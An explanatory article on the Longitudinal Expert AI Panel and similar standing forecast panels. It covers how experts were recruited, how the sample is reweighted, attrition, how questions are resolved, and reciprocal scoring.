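# Longitudinal expert panels that track AI forecasts over years

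## What a standing forecast panel is and why one was built for AI

A standing forecast panel is a fixed group of people who repeatedly answer questions about the future whose answers can be checked by a set date. Researchers can then follow each person's forecasts over the years and score them as events occur. The main example for artificial intelligence is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started in June 2025. Roughly once a month, its members make forecasts such as the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI, or the chance that AI causes a major disaster by 2050. The project's first working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), describes LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts.

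When the panel began, heads of AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman systems between 2026 and 2029, while sceptics expected a modest boost to productivity at most. Murphy and colleagues complain that such views were rarely stated precisely enough to be proved wrong.

### Forecasts, resolution and superforecasters

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that an event will happen by a given date. A single forecast is hard to fault, because an event given a 30% chance can happen without the forecaster having made a mistake. Forecasts can be tested across many questions, since about three in ten of the events that a good forecaster puts at 30% should happen.

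Where the subject is a quantity, LEAP's members give quantile forecasts, meaning values that they expect the outcome to stay below with a stated probability. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's 50% value was 18% and the 25% value was 9%. In other words, even odds that the share ends up above 18%, and three chances in four that it reaches at least 9%. (The median expert is the middle answer when all the experts' answers stand in order, not a particular person.)

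Resolving a question means comparing the forecasts with what happened, under criteria written beforehand. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked forecasters in which year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems performed at gold level in July 2025, after which FRI could score the answers. A prediction that AI will "transform society" can't be resolved, because no particular observation would prove it wrong.

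A superforecaster is someone who was highly accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Most of those in LEAP qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose parent company keeps the list of superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, who found that these people stayed accurate over several years, which suggests that their first good year was not just luck. But they were tested mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, so their accuracy may not carry over to AI, especially to forecasts for 2100.

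### What a panel can show that other designs cannot

A one-time survey shows how opinions were distributed on a given date, and if the questions are precise, someone can score the answers afterwards. But it cannot show whether respondents later change their minds.

Repeating the survey is less helpful if the respondents are new each time. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the best-known series in this field, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median date for even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. Some of that 13-year shift in about a year must be researchers reacting to what they had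 seen in between, but some may be due to different researchers replying, and the two medians can't show how much each contributed. Two follow-up studies matched part of their samples to answers from 2016, which Murphy and colleagues count as the nearest thing to a panel of AI experts before LEAP.

In a forecasting tournament, participants answer a set list of questions within a limited period, and the organisers rank them by accuracy. This is the best design for finding out who predicts well, but only people willing to compete enter, so their answers are weak evidence of what a profession believes. Participants also cannot update their answers after the contest closes. FRI's own tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its next batch of questions resolves in 2030, when the forecasts will be eight years old.

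On open platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, by contrast, anyone can join and can revise a forecast on the day news breaks. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus median for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most kinds of work, moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Collective forecasts have a strong record on short-term questions. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the subject of EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the rates at which events occurred, though with systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. Sarma and colleagues caution that markets on distant questions are thin and easier to manipulate because bettors dislike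 tying up money for decades. They also note that a platform must narrow "AGI" to something it can resolve, which probably makes its forecast dates earlier. An open crowd also doesn't represent any known group, so a minister can't use Metaculus to find out what economists think about AI.

With a panel, researchers can trace a change in the median to changes in individual members' forecasts. They can also compare economists, computer scientists and superforecasters on the same questions in the same weeks, and build up a track record for each person. Each monthly round of LEAP, called a wave, has five or six questions. If the waves ran strictly monthly, a member who answered every one for three years would face about 200 questions. Many of those will not resolve for years, but even a fraction of them would make a longer track record than most AI experts have ever had.

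A standing panel has drawbacks. Members drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Monthly rounds are also slower than a prediction market. FRI shows members how their forecasts compare with everyone else's, and will show them how accurate they have been. This feedback is partly meant to make individuals better forecasters, and it should. But the case for averaging a crowd's forecasts rests on its members making independent errors, and people who have read last month's median are less independent than they were. If the experts' forecasts converge over three years, it will be hard to tell whether they learned the same things or imitated each other.

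The wording of a question affects the level of the answers, whatever the survey's design. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform humans at every task, although the two descriptions sound similar. A panel can keep its wording fixed from year to year, so that changes in the answers do not come from changes in the wording.

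### The dispute over extinction

Scores for predicting electricity use or benchmark results might matter outside the field because of a disagreement about extinction risk in FRI's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the contest, 169 subject experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various global disasters and tried to persuade one another, but the two groups remained far apart after months of structured argument. FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For extinction from all causes, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% and 1%, a ratio of six to one, compared with nearly eight to one for AI alone.

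The experts know the technology, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its dangers, and colleagues who talk mostly to each other can come to hold similar views. The superforecasters have a proven record of judgement, but they earned it on questions where the past is a fair guide. Starting from past frequencies may not work for a technology without precedent.

Part of the gap is a disagreement about how fast AI will advance. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their figure for extinction when FRI told them to suppose that AGI, or AI with comparably large effects on society, arrives by 2070. Speed is something that near-term questions can inform. The rest of the gap concerns what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, and no benchmark score in 2027 bears on that so directly. (The experts' figure would presumably rise under the same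 supposition too, so agreement about speed need not close the gap.)

A natural proposal follows, and it goes in steps:

1. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to make use of the score, and if the event occurs there will be nobody to do the scoring.
2. Researchers can score forecasts about the next year or two.
3. So they should put near and distant questions to the same people, and score the near ones.
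4. On the distant questions, they should then give more weight to whoever did well.

Murphy and colleagues offer a version of this as "one potential path forward" for policymakers when experts disagree about the long run. It assumes that accuracy about the near future is a sign of accuracy about a distant and unprecedented one, which needs testing. Even if that is true, giving accurate forecasters extra weight matters only if their long-run views differ from those of inaccurate forecasters. Early evidence for such a difference is discouraging. Among the 2022 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks.

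FRI's researchers knew of the difficulty before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, also co-wrote the LEAP paper. So the panel is better understood as a way to gather data that could test the assumption than as a project that takes it for granted.

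### LEAP's purpose, funding and timetable

Earlier surveys of AI experts had, in the view of Murphy and colleagues, five problems:

1. They drew their samples mostly from authors at computer science and machine-learning conferences, and those who replied may have differed from those who did not.
2. Surveys taken once could not follow views that change.
3. Vague questions let forecasters with opposite views each claim to have been right.
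4. Long-range forecasts offered no way to judge their credibility in time for the decisions that depend on them.
5. Forecasting takes more effort than most respondents give a survey, and few surveys gave them a reason to report what they really believed.

FRI's remedies are a wider pool of experts, repeated waves, written resolution criteria, a mix of near and distant dates, and pay that depends partly on accuracy. Most of these are more careful survey methods, and readers can check immediately whether FRI has used them. Long-range forecasts pose a different kind of problem. Asking both near and distant questions helps FRI study it, but FRI still has to find out whether forecasters' accuracy on the near ones predicts their accuracy on the distant ones.

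In its first report the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and researchers on AI policy. Not everyone answers each time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had replies from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. FRI sought out the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, who are not quite the same group as those who know most. This suits the panel's purpose, because if these experts turn out to forecast badly, governments will learn something about the advice they already take.

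Eleven of the paper's 23 authors work at FRI, and most of the others are university researchers. Funding came from Craig Falls and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in a notice on its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which is separate from the programme behind the LEAP grant. FRI plans to run the panel for at least three years, until mid-2028 or later, so it will probably need more money after the initial two-year grant.

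The first ten waves took about thirteen months, a little slower than one a month.

| Wave | Dates | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From June 2025 | General AI progress |
| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | AI in science and medicine |
| 3 | Complete by 10 November 2025 | Adoption and social effects |
| 4 | Complete by February 2026 | AI research and development |
| 5–7 | Results out from 23 February 2026 | Security and geopolitics; economic effects; robotics |
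| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AI timelines and long-run impact |
| 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Major risks |
| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | Benefits |

Good Judgment, the company that keeps the list of superforecasters, disputes the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) summary of Wave 5 in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which is also the source for that wave's date. Some themes follow a particular argument about AI. Wave 4, reported in FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered the idea that AI systems that help build their successors could set off an explosion of capabilities. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave the results of Wave 9 and announced a wave on benefits as a counterpoint. That wave followed within days and was reported in FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and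 Wealth Without Happiness*.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had planned to start repeating old questions in the panel's second year. It repeated the first one slightly early, in Wave 8, when it again asked a Wave 1 question about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves, nine months apart, so FRI can tell which of them changed their forecasts, in which direction and by how much.

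## Recruiting experts and keeping them on the panel

LEAP's medians depend on who answers its surveys. Murphy and colleagues describe how FRI drew up a list of names for each of the four expert groups, in enough detail for an outsider to dispute the choices.

### Building the lists

For computer science, FRI searched OpenAlex, a public database of academic work, for papers on AI and computer vision from 2012 onwards and took the 200 authors with the most total citations. Citations accumulate over a career, so FRI added 100 people who had published their first paper within the past twelve years. The search covered subjects as varied as reinforcement learning, mineral prospecting and earthquake warnings, so a highly cited author on the list may know little about chatbots.

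FRI found more young researchers through NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. For each accepted paper, it multiplied each reviewer's rating by that reviewer's stated confidence, summed the products, and divided by N^0.9, where N is the number of reviews. Dividing by N would give a plain average. Using N^0.9 instead slightly raises the scores of papers with more reviews, so a paper with five reviews scores about 5% higher than one with three reviews and the same average. FRI then approached the first authors of the top-scoring papers, mostly from the latest conferences.

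FRI also selected most of the economists by citation count. It ranked researchers who write on the economics of AI and added a smaller group who study growth and innovation in general. It meant to invite 50 people from this smaller group but invited 57 by mistake. It also included 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, which polls prominent economists on policy.

For industry, FRI ranked companies by the computing power behind their models and, separately, by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. From each ranking, it sought ten people at each of the top five companies and six at each of the next ten. FRI also compiled a second list of randomly chosen technical staff at the 30 AI companies that had raised the most money, including Waymo and Anduril. It aimed for 550 names on this list and found 370. The financial database it used,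 Crunchbase, had no contact details for three of the ten best-funded companies, so nobody from those three could be recruited through this list.

FRI built the policy list more simply, by identifying 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and picking five research staff at random from each. It also took the 173 people *TIME* magazine named among the most influential in AI in 2023 and 2024, and assigned each person who fitted one of the four groups to that group.

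Too few of the 1,773 people on these first lists agreed to join, so FRI expanded the lists to 4,013 people. It went further down the citation rankings and invited professors from top computer science departments, people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI, and more company staff. It also invited more researchers from the think tanks with the lowest response rates.

In the last stage of recruitment, FRI asked respondents to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which produced another 172 invitees. Asking for people they would disagree with is a sensible precaution, because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. A referred expert had to qualify for one of the existing lists or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers). Only seven who enrolled did not meet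 these criteria.

The other two groups were easier to find. FRI invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, and 60 are on the panel. To recruit members of the public, it wrote to about 2,600 Americans who had worked hard on its earlier online studies. It then looked for Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school, because the first round had brought in too few of either.

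### Who joined

The table compares everyone on the full lists with those who completed at least one of the first three surveys. The last column shows the panel after FRI regrouped its members by current employer.

| Group | Names on the lists | Took part | Share | Panel members after regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
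| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

Referred experts probably make up much of the difference of 59 between the two totals. The regrouping raised the industry count because some of the scientists FRI found through their publications now work at AI companies.

About one in fourteen of the listed experts took part, compared with roughly nine in ten of the invited superforecasters. The most famous people were no more likely to take part than the rest. The panel includes ten of the 200 most-cited authors in AI and 12 of the 173 *TIME* honorees. Many of its members are nonetheless senior. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions, and 54 of the 68 economists are professors. The policy group is more concentrated, with 75 of its 119 members working at 17 organisations.

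Murphy and colleagues found that respondents were similar to invitees on most of the traits they compared. Half of the respondents had more than ten years' experience in their field, compared with 56% of invitees. Among the most-cited computer scientists, respondents averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for invitees. North Americans were somewhat over-represented, making up 67% of respondents and 60% of the target.

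Two differences between invitees and respondents were much larger. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, were 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI labs (the ten companies that built the twenty models trained with the most computing power) were 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Invitees with Effective Altruist ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as those without them, and top-lab employees were about 40% as likely as those who worked elsewhere.

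FRI deliberately defined ties to Effective Altruism broadly. It counted anyone who endorsed the movement or identified with it, anyone with past or present funding links to it, directly or through an employer, and anyone whose work centred on AI safety or global catastrophic risks, so a safety researcher who dislikes Effective Altruism would count as affiliated. The label therefore identifies people with a professional interest in AI disasters more reliably than it identifies members of the movement. People with that interest may well expect faster progress or worse outcomes than their colleagues do.

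### What reweighting can correct

Researchers usually correct a lopsided sample by reweighting it, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the group it should represent. Suppose affiliates answer a question with 40% on average and everyone else averages 20%. With affiliates at 28% of the sample, the mean is 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 20 = 25.6%. To reduce their share to 14%, researchers give each affiliate a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of about 1.19, which lowers the mean to 0.14 × 40 + 0.86 × 20 = 22.8%.

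LEAP weights its experts to match the original 1,773 names on experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top lab. It also gives each of the four expert groups a quarter of the total weight, so the 119 policy researchers together count for no more than the 68 economists. To match several traits at once, FRI uses raking, a standard method in opinion polls. A program adjusts the weights to fit the first trait, then the second, and so on, and repeats the cycle because each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones. Experts who joined through the later lists or referrals count towards the results but do not change the weighting targets.

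Murphy and colleagues report that reweighting barely changed their results. The typical change in the experts' medians was zero in each of the first three waves, and the largest, in Wave 2, was 0.38 standard deviations of the forecasts on that question.

This is only somewhat reassuring, because reweighting can leave the median unchanged even when the people FRI weighted down gave very different answers from the rest. If every affiliate in the invented example answered 40 and everyone else answered 20, the median would be 20 both before and after reweighting.

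The more serious limit is that reweighting corrects only for traits that were measured. It assumes that, among people of the same age, profession, affiliation and so on, those who answered think like those who did not. But people may also join because they enjoy forecasting, have strong opinions about AI, or are having a quiet year. If any of these correlates with expecting faster or slower progress, the weighted median will be biased, and researchers will not be able to detect the bias from the data.

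Applying the results to everyone on the lists depends heavily on the assumption that the experts who didn't take part think like those who did. Suppose that 60% of participants expect some outcome. Because participants are only 7% of the people on the lists, the share of the whole list who expect it could be anywhere from 4% to 97%, depending on what the other 93% think. It is implausible that the two groups differ that much, but the assumption that they are similar comes from outside the survey. Murphy and colleagues accept that the traits they used might not capture all the variation in opinion.

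### Missing company insiders

The low turnout from AI companies matters because their staff see models before release and know what their employers plan to spend. Of the 76 industry members, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP's median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of these companies do, and it would help to know whether the companies' engineers agree with their bosses or with the panel. The 20 members' answers are weak evidence on this question because the group is small and most of their colleagues chose not to answer.

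However, the effect on the overall median is limited. Even if every top-lab employee gave a higher forecast than anyone else on the panel, raising their share of the sample from 8% to the proper 18% would move the overall median from about the 54th percentile of everyone else's answers to about the 61st. That shift would be noticeable on a question where opinions are widely spread, but it would not turn a cautious panel into a bullish one. Reweighting already makes most of this correction by roughly doubling the influence of the few lab employees who answered, but it cannot correct for any differences between them and the colleagues who didn't.

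Members may also skip a question on which they have inside information, and several have done so. The rule is fair to the other forecasters, since there are prizes for accuracy. But when members use it, the panel loses its best-informed forecasts on the questions where they would help most, and reweighting the remaining answers can't replace them. The rule will also make it harder to find out whether insiders forecast better than outsiders, because the insiders' records will have gaps where they had the greatest advantage.

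### Pay and effort

LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 for each one they complete. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 a survey. LEAP also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The fees work out at about $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters, whose fees were about half as large. The true hourly rates are lower, because the survey timer stops whenever someone leaves the page, even to look something up. By comparison, the Pew Research Center aims for ten to fifteen minutes in surveys of its American Trends Panel, a standing public opinion panel.

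At Wave 2 turnout, these fees come to about $59,000 a wave. Eighteen such waves would use up Open Philanthropy's entire grant, without counting prizes or staff.

The Social Science Prediction Platform uses pay differently to keep people on its panel. According to its *About the Forecasting Panel*, members, who forecast the results of social science studies, receive $200 for each half-year in which they complete at least 80% of the surveys. If the platform posts 20 projects, someone who completes 16 earns $12.50 for each, and someone who completes 15 earns nothing from the scheme. This rule gives members a strong incentive to continue while they can still reach the target, but none once they have missed it. LEAP pays a fee for each survey, so members who skip a month lose only that month's fee and can easily come back, which probably suits busy professors better.

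Paying panelists can attract people who rush through the surveys. LEAP removes anyone who averages under 15 minutes a survey and writes fewer than ten words per explanation. FRI requires both conditions because members who skip questions over inside information will finish quickly for a legitimate reason. FRI removed two experts and 35 members of the public under this rule over the first three waves.

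The test is lenient. A person can pass it by spending ten minutes on a survey and writing twelve words per answer, or by pasting in a paragraph from a chatbot. But most members do far more than the minimum. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words, and nearly half of the superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words.

### Who leaves

The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between Wave 1 and Wave 2, but by only 4% between Wave 2 and Wave 3. Panels often lose the most people early on, because those who joined without much thought leave once they find out how much work it is. Between Wave 2 and Wave 3, the fall was smallest among economists (1.7%) and largest among policy researchers (7.2%).

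In LEAP's second wave, 277 experts replied, or 82% of the 339 who answered at least one of the first three surveys. By the same measure, turnout was 88% among economists and 75% in industry, so the group that was hardest to recruit was also the most likely to miss this wave. Of the 60 superforecasters, 58 replied. The expert counts are inconsistent with the 23% fall, because wave 1 cannot have had more than 339 experts and a fall from 339 to 277 is only 18%. FRI presumably counted experts differently for the two figures.

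The best evidence on retention in 2026 is that the Forecasting Research Institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters between Waves 1 and 8. Since the panel had only 60 superforecasters, at least 204 of these people were experts, or 60% of the original 339. The true retention rate is somewhat higher, because some of the 339 joined after Wave 1 and could not be matched. The institute's summary of Wave 10 breaks down the forecasts by group but gives no headcount, so it does not show whether participation has fallen since Wave 8.

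Losing members does the most harm when those who leave think differently from those who stay. If 50 experts on a panel of 100 always answer 30% and the other 50 always answer 10%, the mean is 20%. If 20 of the low forecasters get bored and leave, the mean rises to 22.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Readers could easily mistake this for growing confidence in AI. The mean could also fall if the people who expect the fastest progress are the busiest and drop out first.

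The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions about the American economy since 1968, also has this problem because people drop out, miss quarters and join. In *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts by a Panel of Changing Composition*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warned against assuming that every change in the survey's average reflects a change of opinion, and recommended comparing the forecasts of people who answered both times. FRI's matched comparison in Wave 8 removes false trends like the one in the example, but it cannot show how the people who left would have answered.

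Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that attrition may affect their measurement of changing views, and they plan to monitor it. Unlike most pollsters, they have forecasts from everyone who left after Wave 1, so FRI can check whether the leavers were unusually bullish or sceptical. If they weren't, attrition would be much less of a worry, although their views could still diverge later from those of the experts who stayed.

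### What repeated answering does to people

Taking a survey can change the person who takes it, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. There is good evidence of it in inflation forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys a panel of American households every month, and each household stays on the panel for up to a year. Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-Through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, found that participants' inflation forecasts, and their uncertainty about them, fell as they continued to take part. Being asked about inflation apparently led them to pay attention to it.

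Something similar probably happens in LEAP, though more in some groups than in others. A researcher at an AI company has little to gain from a monthly reminder to think about AI, but an economist who studies growth may gain much more, and a member of the public more still. After three years of monthly surveys at 44 minutes each, the median expert will have spent about 26 hours forecasting AI, mostly on questions outside their own specialty. This should make the members better forecasters, but it also makes them less representative of economists and computer scientists outside the panel.

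The questionnaires also give all members the same background information on each question, including past figures where possible. For the share of work hours that generative AI assists, members saw a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and elsewhere. A later version put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Anyone who reasoned upwards from 2% started too low, and because everyone saw the same number, averaging their forecasts would not cancel the error. Murphy and colleagues concede that shared background makes members less independent, but without it many experts would have to guess the current figures before making a forecast.

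Researchers can measure the effect of repeated answering if new people keep joining the panel. FRI could compare new recruits with members who joined from the same lists two years earlier, using their answers to the same question in the same month. Once FRI has adjusted for the kinds of people who tend to stay, a remaining difference would suggest how membership has affected people's answers. LEAP already lets people join late, so FRI could make this comparison without redesigning the panel.

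## Writing questions whose answers can be checked

FRI takes ideas for LEAP's questions from research papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the public writings of AI leaders, its academic advisers and the panel members. Turning an idea into a question is harder, because several hundred people must read it the same way and someone must be able to settle it years later without dispute.

### Subjects, formats and dates

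Murphy and colleagues sort the questions into five subjects. Inputs are what AI developers need, such as money and electricity. Capabilities are what the systems can do, adoption is how widely people use them, and impacts are the effects on society. Scenarios combine many outcomes into one description of the future.

| Subject | Example | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Private investment in AI worldwide | 2027, 2030 |
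| Capabilities | Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 |
| Adoption | Share of US adults who use AI for companionship every day | Start of 2028, 2031 and 2041 |
| Impacts | Change in the number of US white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs | Start of 2028 and 2031 |
| Scenarios | Slow, moderate or rapid AI progress | End of 2030 |

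Members give a probability for an event that either happens or doesn't. For most quantities, they give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so that FRI learns how unsure they are as well as what they expect. On a few questions they give only a point estimate, a single number, so FRI can't tell a member who is certain that the answer is 40 from one who is guessing.

Most questions have at least one date within two or three years and another in 2030 or later. FRI can score the forecasts for the earlier dates while the panel is still running. FRI plans to repeat some questions every year and to ask others only once, for example when a new model or a policy debate attracts attention.

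FRI also uses open-ended questions to decide what to ask next. In Wave 1, members described the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in their own words. FRI grouped the replies into seven limitations, including false statements, shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory. In Wave 2, it asked what share of the panel's experts would call each one serious at the end of 2030. This makes the list depend less on FRI's own ideas about where AI falls short.

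### One question from wording to resolution

In Wave 3, FRI asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, as estimated by a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That study is based on a survey in which 3,216 people reported their own use of AI. A forecaster therefore has to predict both how much people will use AI and how much use they will report. Workers may not report AI that runs unnoticed inside email and spreadsheet programs.

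FRI wrote down in advance how it would settle the question:

1. If the St. Louis study has a new edition, FRI uses its figure.
2. If not, FRI selects a similar study, for instance another national survey that measures work hours.
3. If the study gives a range, FRI takes the midpoint.
4. If no acceptable study exists, the panel members estimate the current value themselves.

These rules are good by the standards of most surveys, but they leave gaps. In the question, an expert panel appointed by FRI selects the substitute study, but in the criteria, FRI selects it. The midpoint rule matters more, because the top of the study's latest range is about four times the bottom, which is roughly the growth the median expert expects by 2030.

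The questionnaire also described the outdated starting value of 2% as the average of the study's range, 1.3% to 5.4%, but the midpoint of that range is 3.35%. A member who expected use to quadruple from 2% would have written 8%. If use does quadruple from the revised baseline of 4.1%, the outcome will be about 16%, and FRI will score the member as far too cautious even though the member was right about the growth.

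### Public data and expert judgement

FRI prefers to settle questions using a reputable published source or research it commissions. Murphy and colleagues call this method "ground truth", but some of the sources are much firmer than others.

The FrontierMath question is one of the easier ones to check. The benchmark has hundreds of unpublished problems, most of which take expert mathematicians hours or days, and its developer, the research group Epoch AI, publishes the scores of leading models. The best score was 19% when FRI wrote the question. FRI planned for several ways the benchmark might change. Forecasts cover only the three original tiers of difficulty, not the harder fourth tier that Epoch AI was adding. If Epoch AI alters the original problems, FRI will try to have models tested on the April 2025 version. If Epoch AI stops reporting scores because models get more than 90% right,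 FRI will settle the question with at least three experts from outside the panel. FRI may also adjust or throw out a score if a model saw the problems during training, but it gives no rule for the size of the adjustment, which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

Some other questions under the same heading have no official figure to check against. FRI had to estimate even the starting values, such as AI's share of US electricity (1%) and driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips (0.27%). It calculated the second by dividing about 36,000 daily Waymo rides by an estimated 13.6 million rides of all kinds. Unless better data appear, outside experts will have to make similar estimates to resolve these questions.

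Other questions depend on a judgement about what AI contributed. One concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. FRI counts a solution if AI finds it or substantially assists. To decide whether the assistance was substantial, five mathematicians in the field vote on whether AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. The last condition requires them to guess what people would have managed alone. FRI settles the question as "no" unless there is a credible report of the solution from the Clay Institute, so a proof that appears just before a deadline might not be reported in time.

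FRI will read how companies describe the discovery of each newly approved drug and look for a significant use of AI. Companies may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, or keep their methods secret.

A measure can also stop tracking what it is meant to measure. FRI asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would engage with AI in 2030, as measured by certain keywords in their abstracts. If AI becomes so ordinary that scientists stop mentioning it, this share could fall while use rises. For the question on companionship, the starting value of 6% comes from a poll that did not define the word. FRI will accept later polls that also ask about emotional support or social interaction, and this broader definition could raise the figure even if nobody's behaviour changes.

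### Asking the panel for the present value

Where no public source exists, FRI can use a nowcast. On the due date, it asks the panel members for their best estimate of the current value and treats the combined estimate as the outcome.

A nowcast is easier than a forecast because members don't have to predict anything. But the same people supply both the forecasts and the answer, so a misconception they share can affect both. AI researchers may overestimate how much office workers use AI, since their own colleagues use it all day. If they make this mistake in 2025 and again in 2027, their forecasts will appear accurate. Members who gave high forecasts also have a small incentive to give high nowcasts, though one person among several hundred can barely move a median.

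FRI therefore needs a way to reward honest nowcasts when it has no outcome to compare them with. It expects to use intersubjective scoring, in which a member's score depends on other people's answers. Murphy and colleagues report that FRI is still running experiments to choose a method, and that no question in the first three waves uses this kind of resolution. They name two candidates, choice matching and reciprocal scoring. In choice matching, people pick an answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. Their score depends partly on how accurate those predictions were among people who picked the same answer. FRI's researchers helped develop reciprocal scoring.

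### Reciprocal scoring

Under reciprocal scoring, organisers divide accurate forecasters into two teams that do not communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can settle in time, such as the effects of policies that governments never tried, or events a century away.

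The idea is that the truth is the easiest thing for strangers to agree on. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and they win only if their answers match. They could all write zero, or all write 100 million after a quick search, or all do serious work and write 500 million. Each outcome is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses. But suppose they know that at least one of them always does serious work, and they expect that serious work leads everyone to the same number. Then they can win only by matching that person, so all three have to do the work.

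Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize for agreeing with the others, with weight π. The best report is the weighted average

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others' reports) / (α + π).

If each person has an independent and unbiased clue about the truth, both quantities in the numerator are the same. Each person's best guess about the truth is then also their best guess about what others with equally good clues will report, so an honest answer is the most profitable one.

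The first of the paper's two studies was an experiment on questions whose outcomes would become known. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and oil prices, giving five quantiles for each. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group could win $100 for being close to the actual outcomes, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the control group was offered only a lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

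| Group | What earned a prize | People | Error of the 50% forecast | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Closeness to superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | Closeness to the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are medians on a scale where the control group has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and lower is better. On the 50% forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both beat the lottery. On all five quantiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (p = 0.03).

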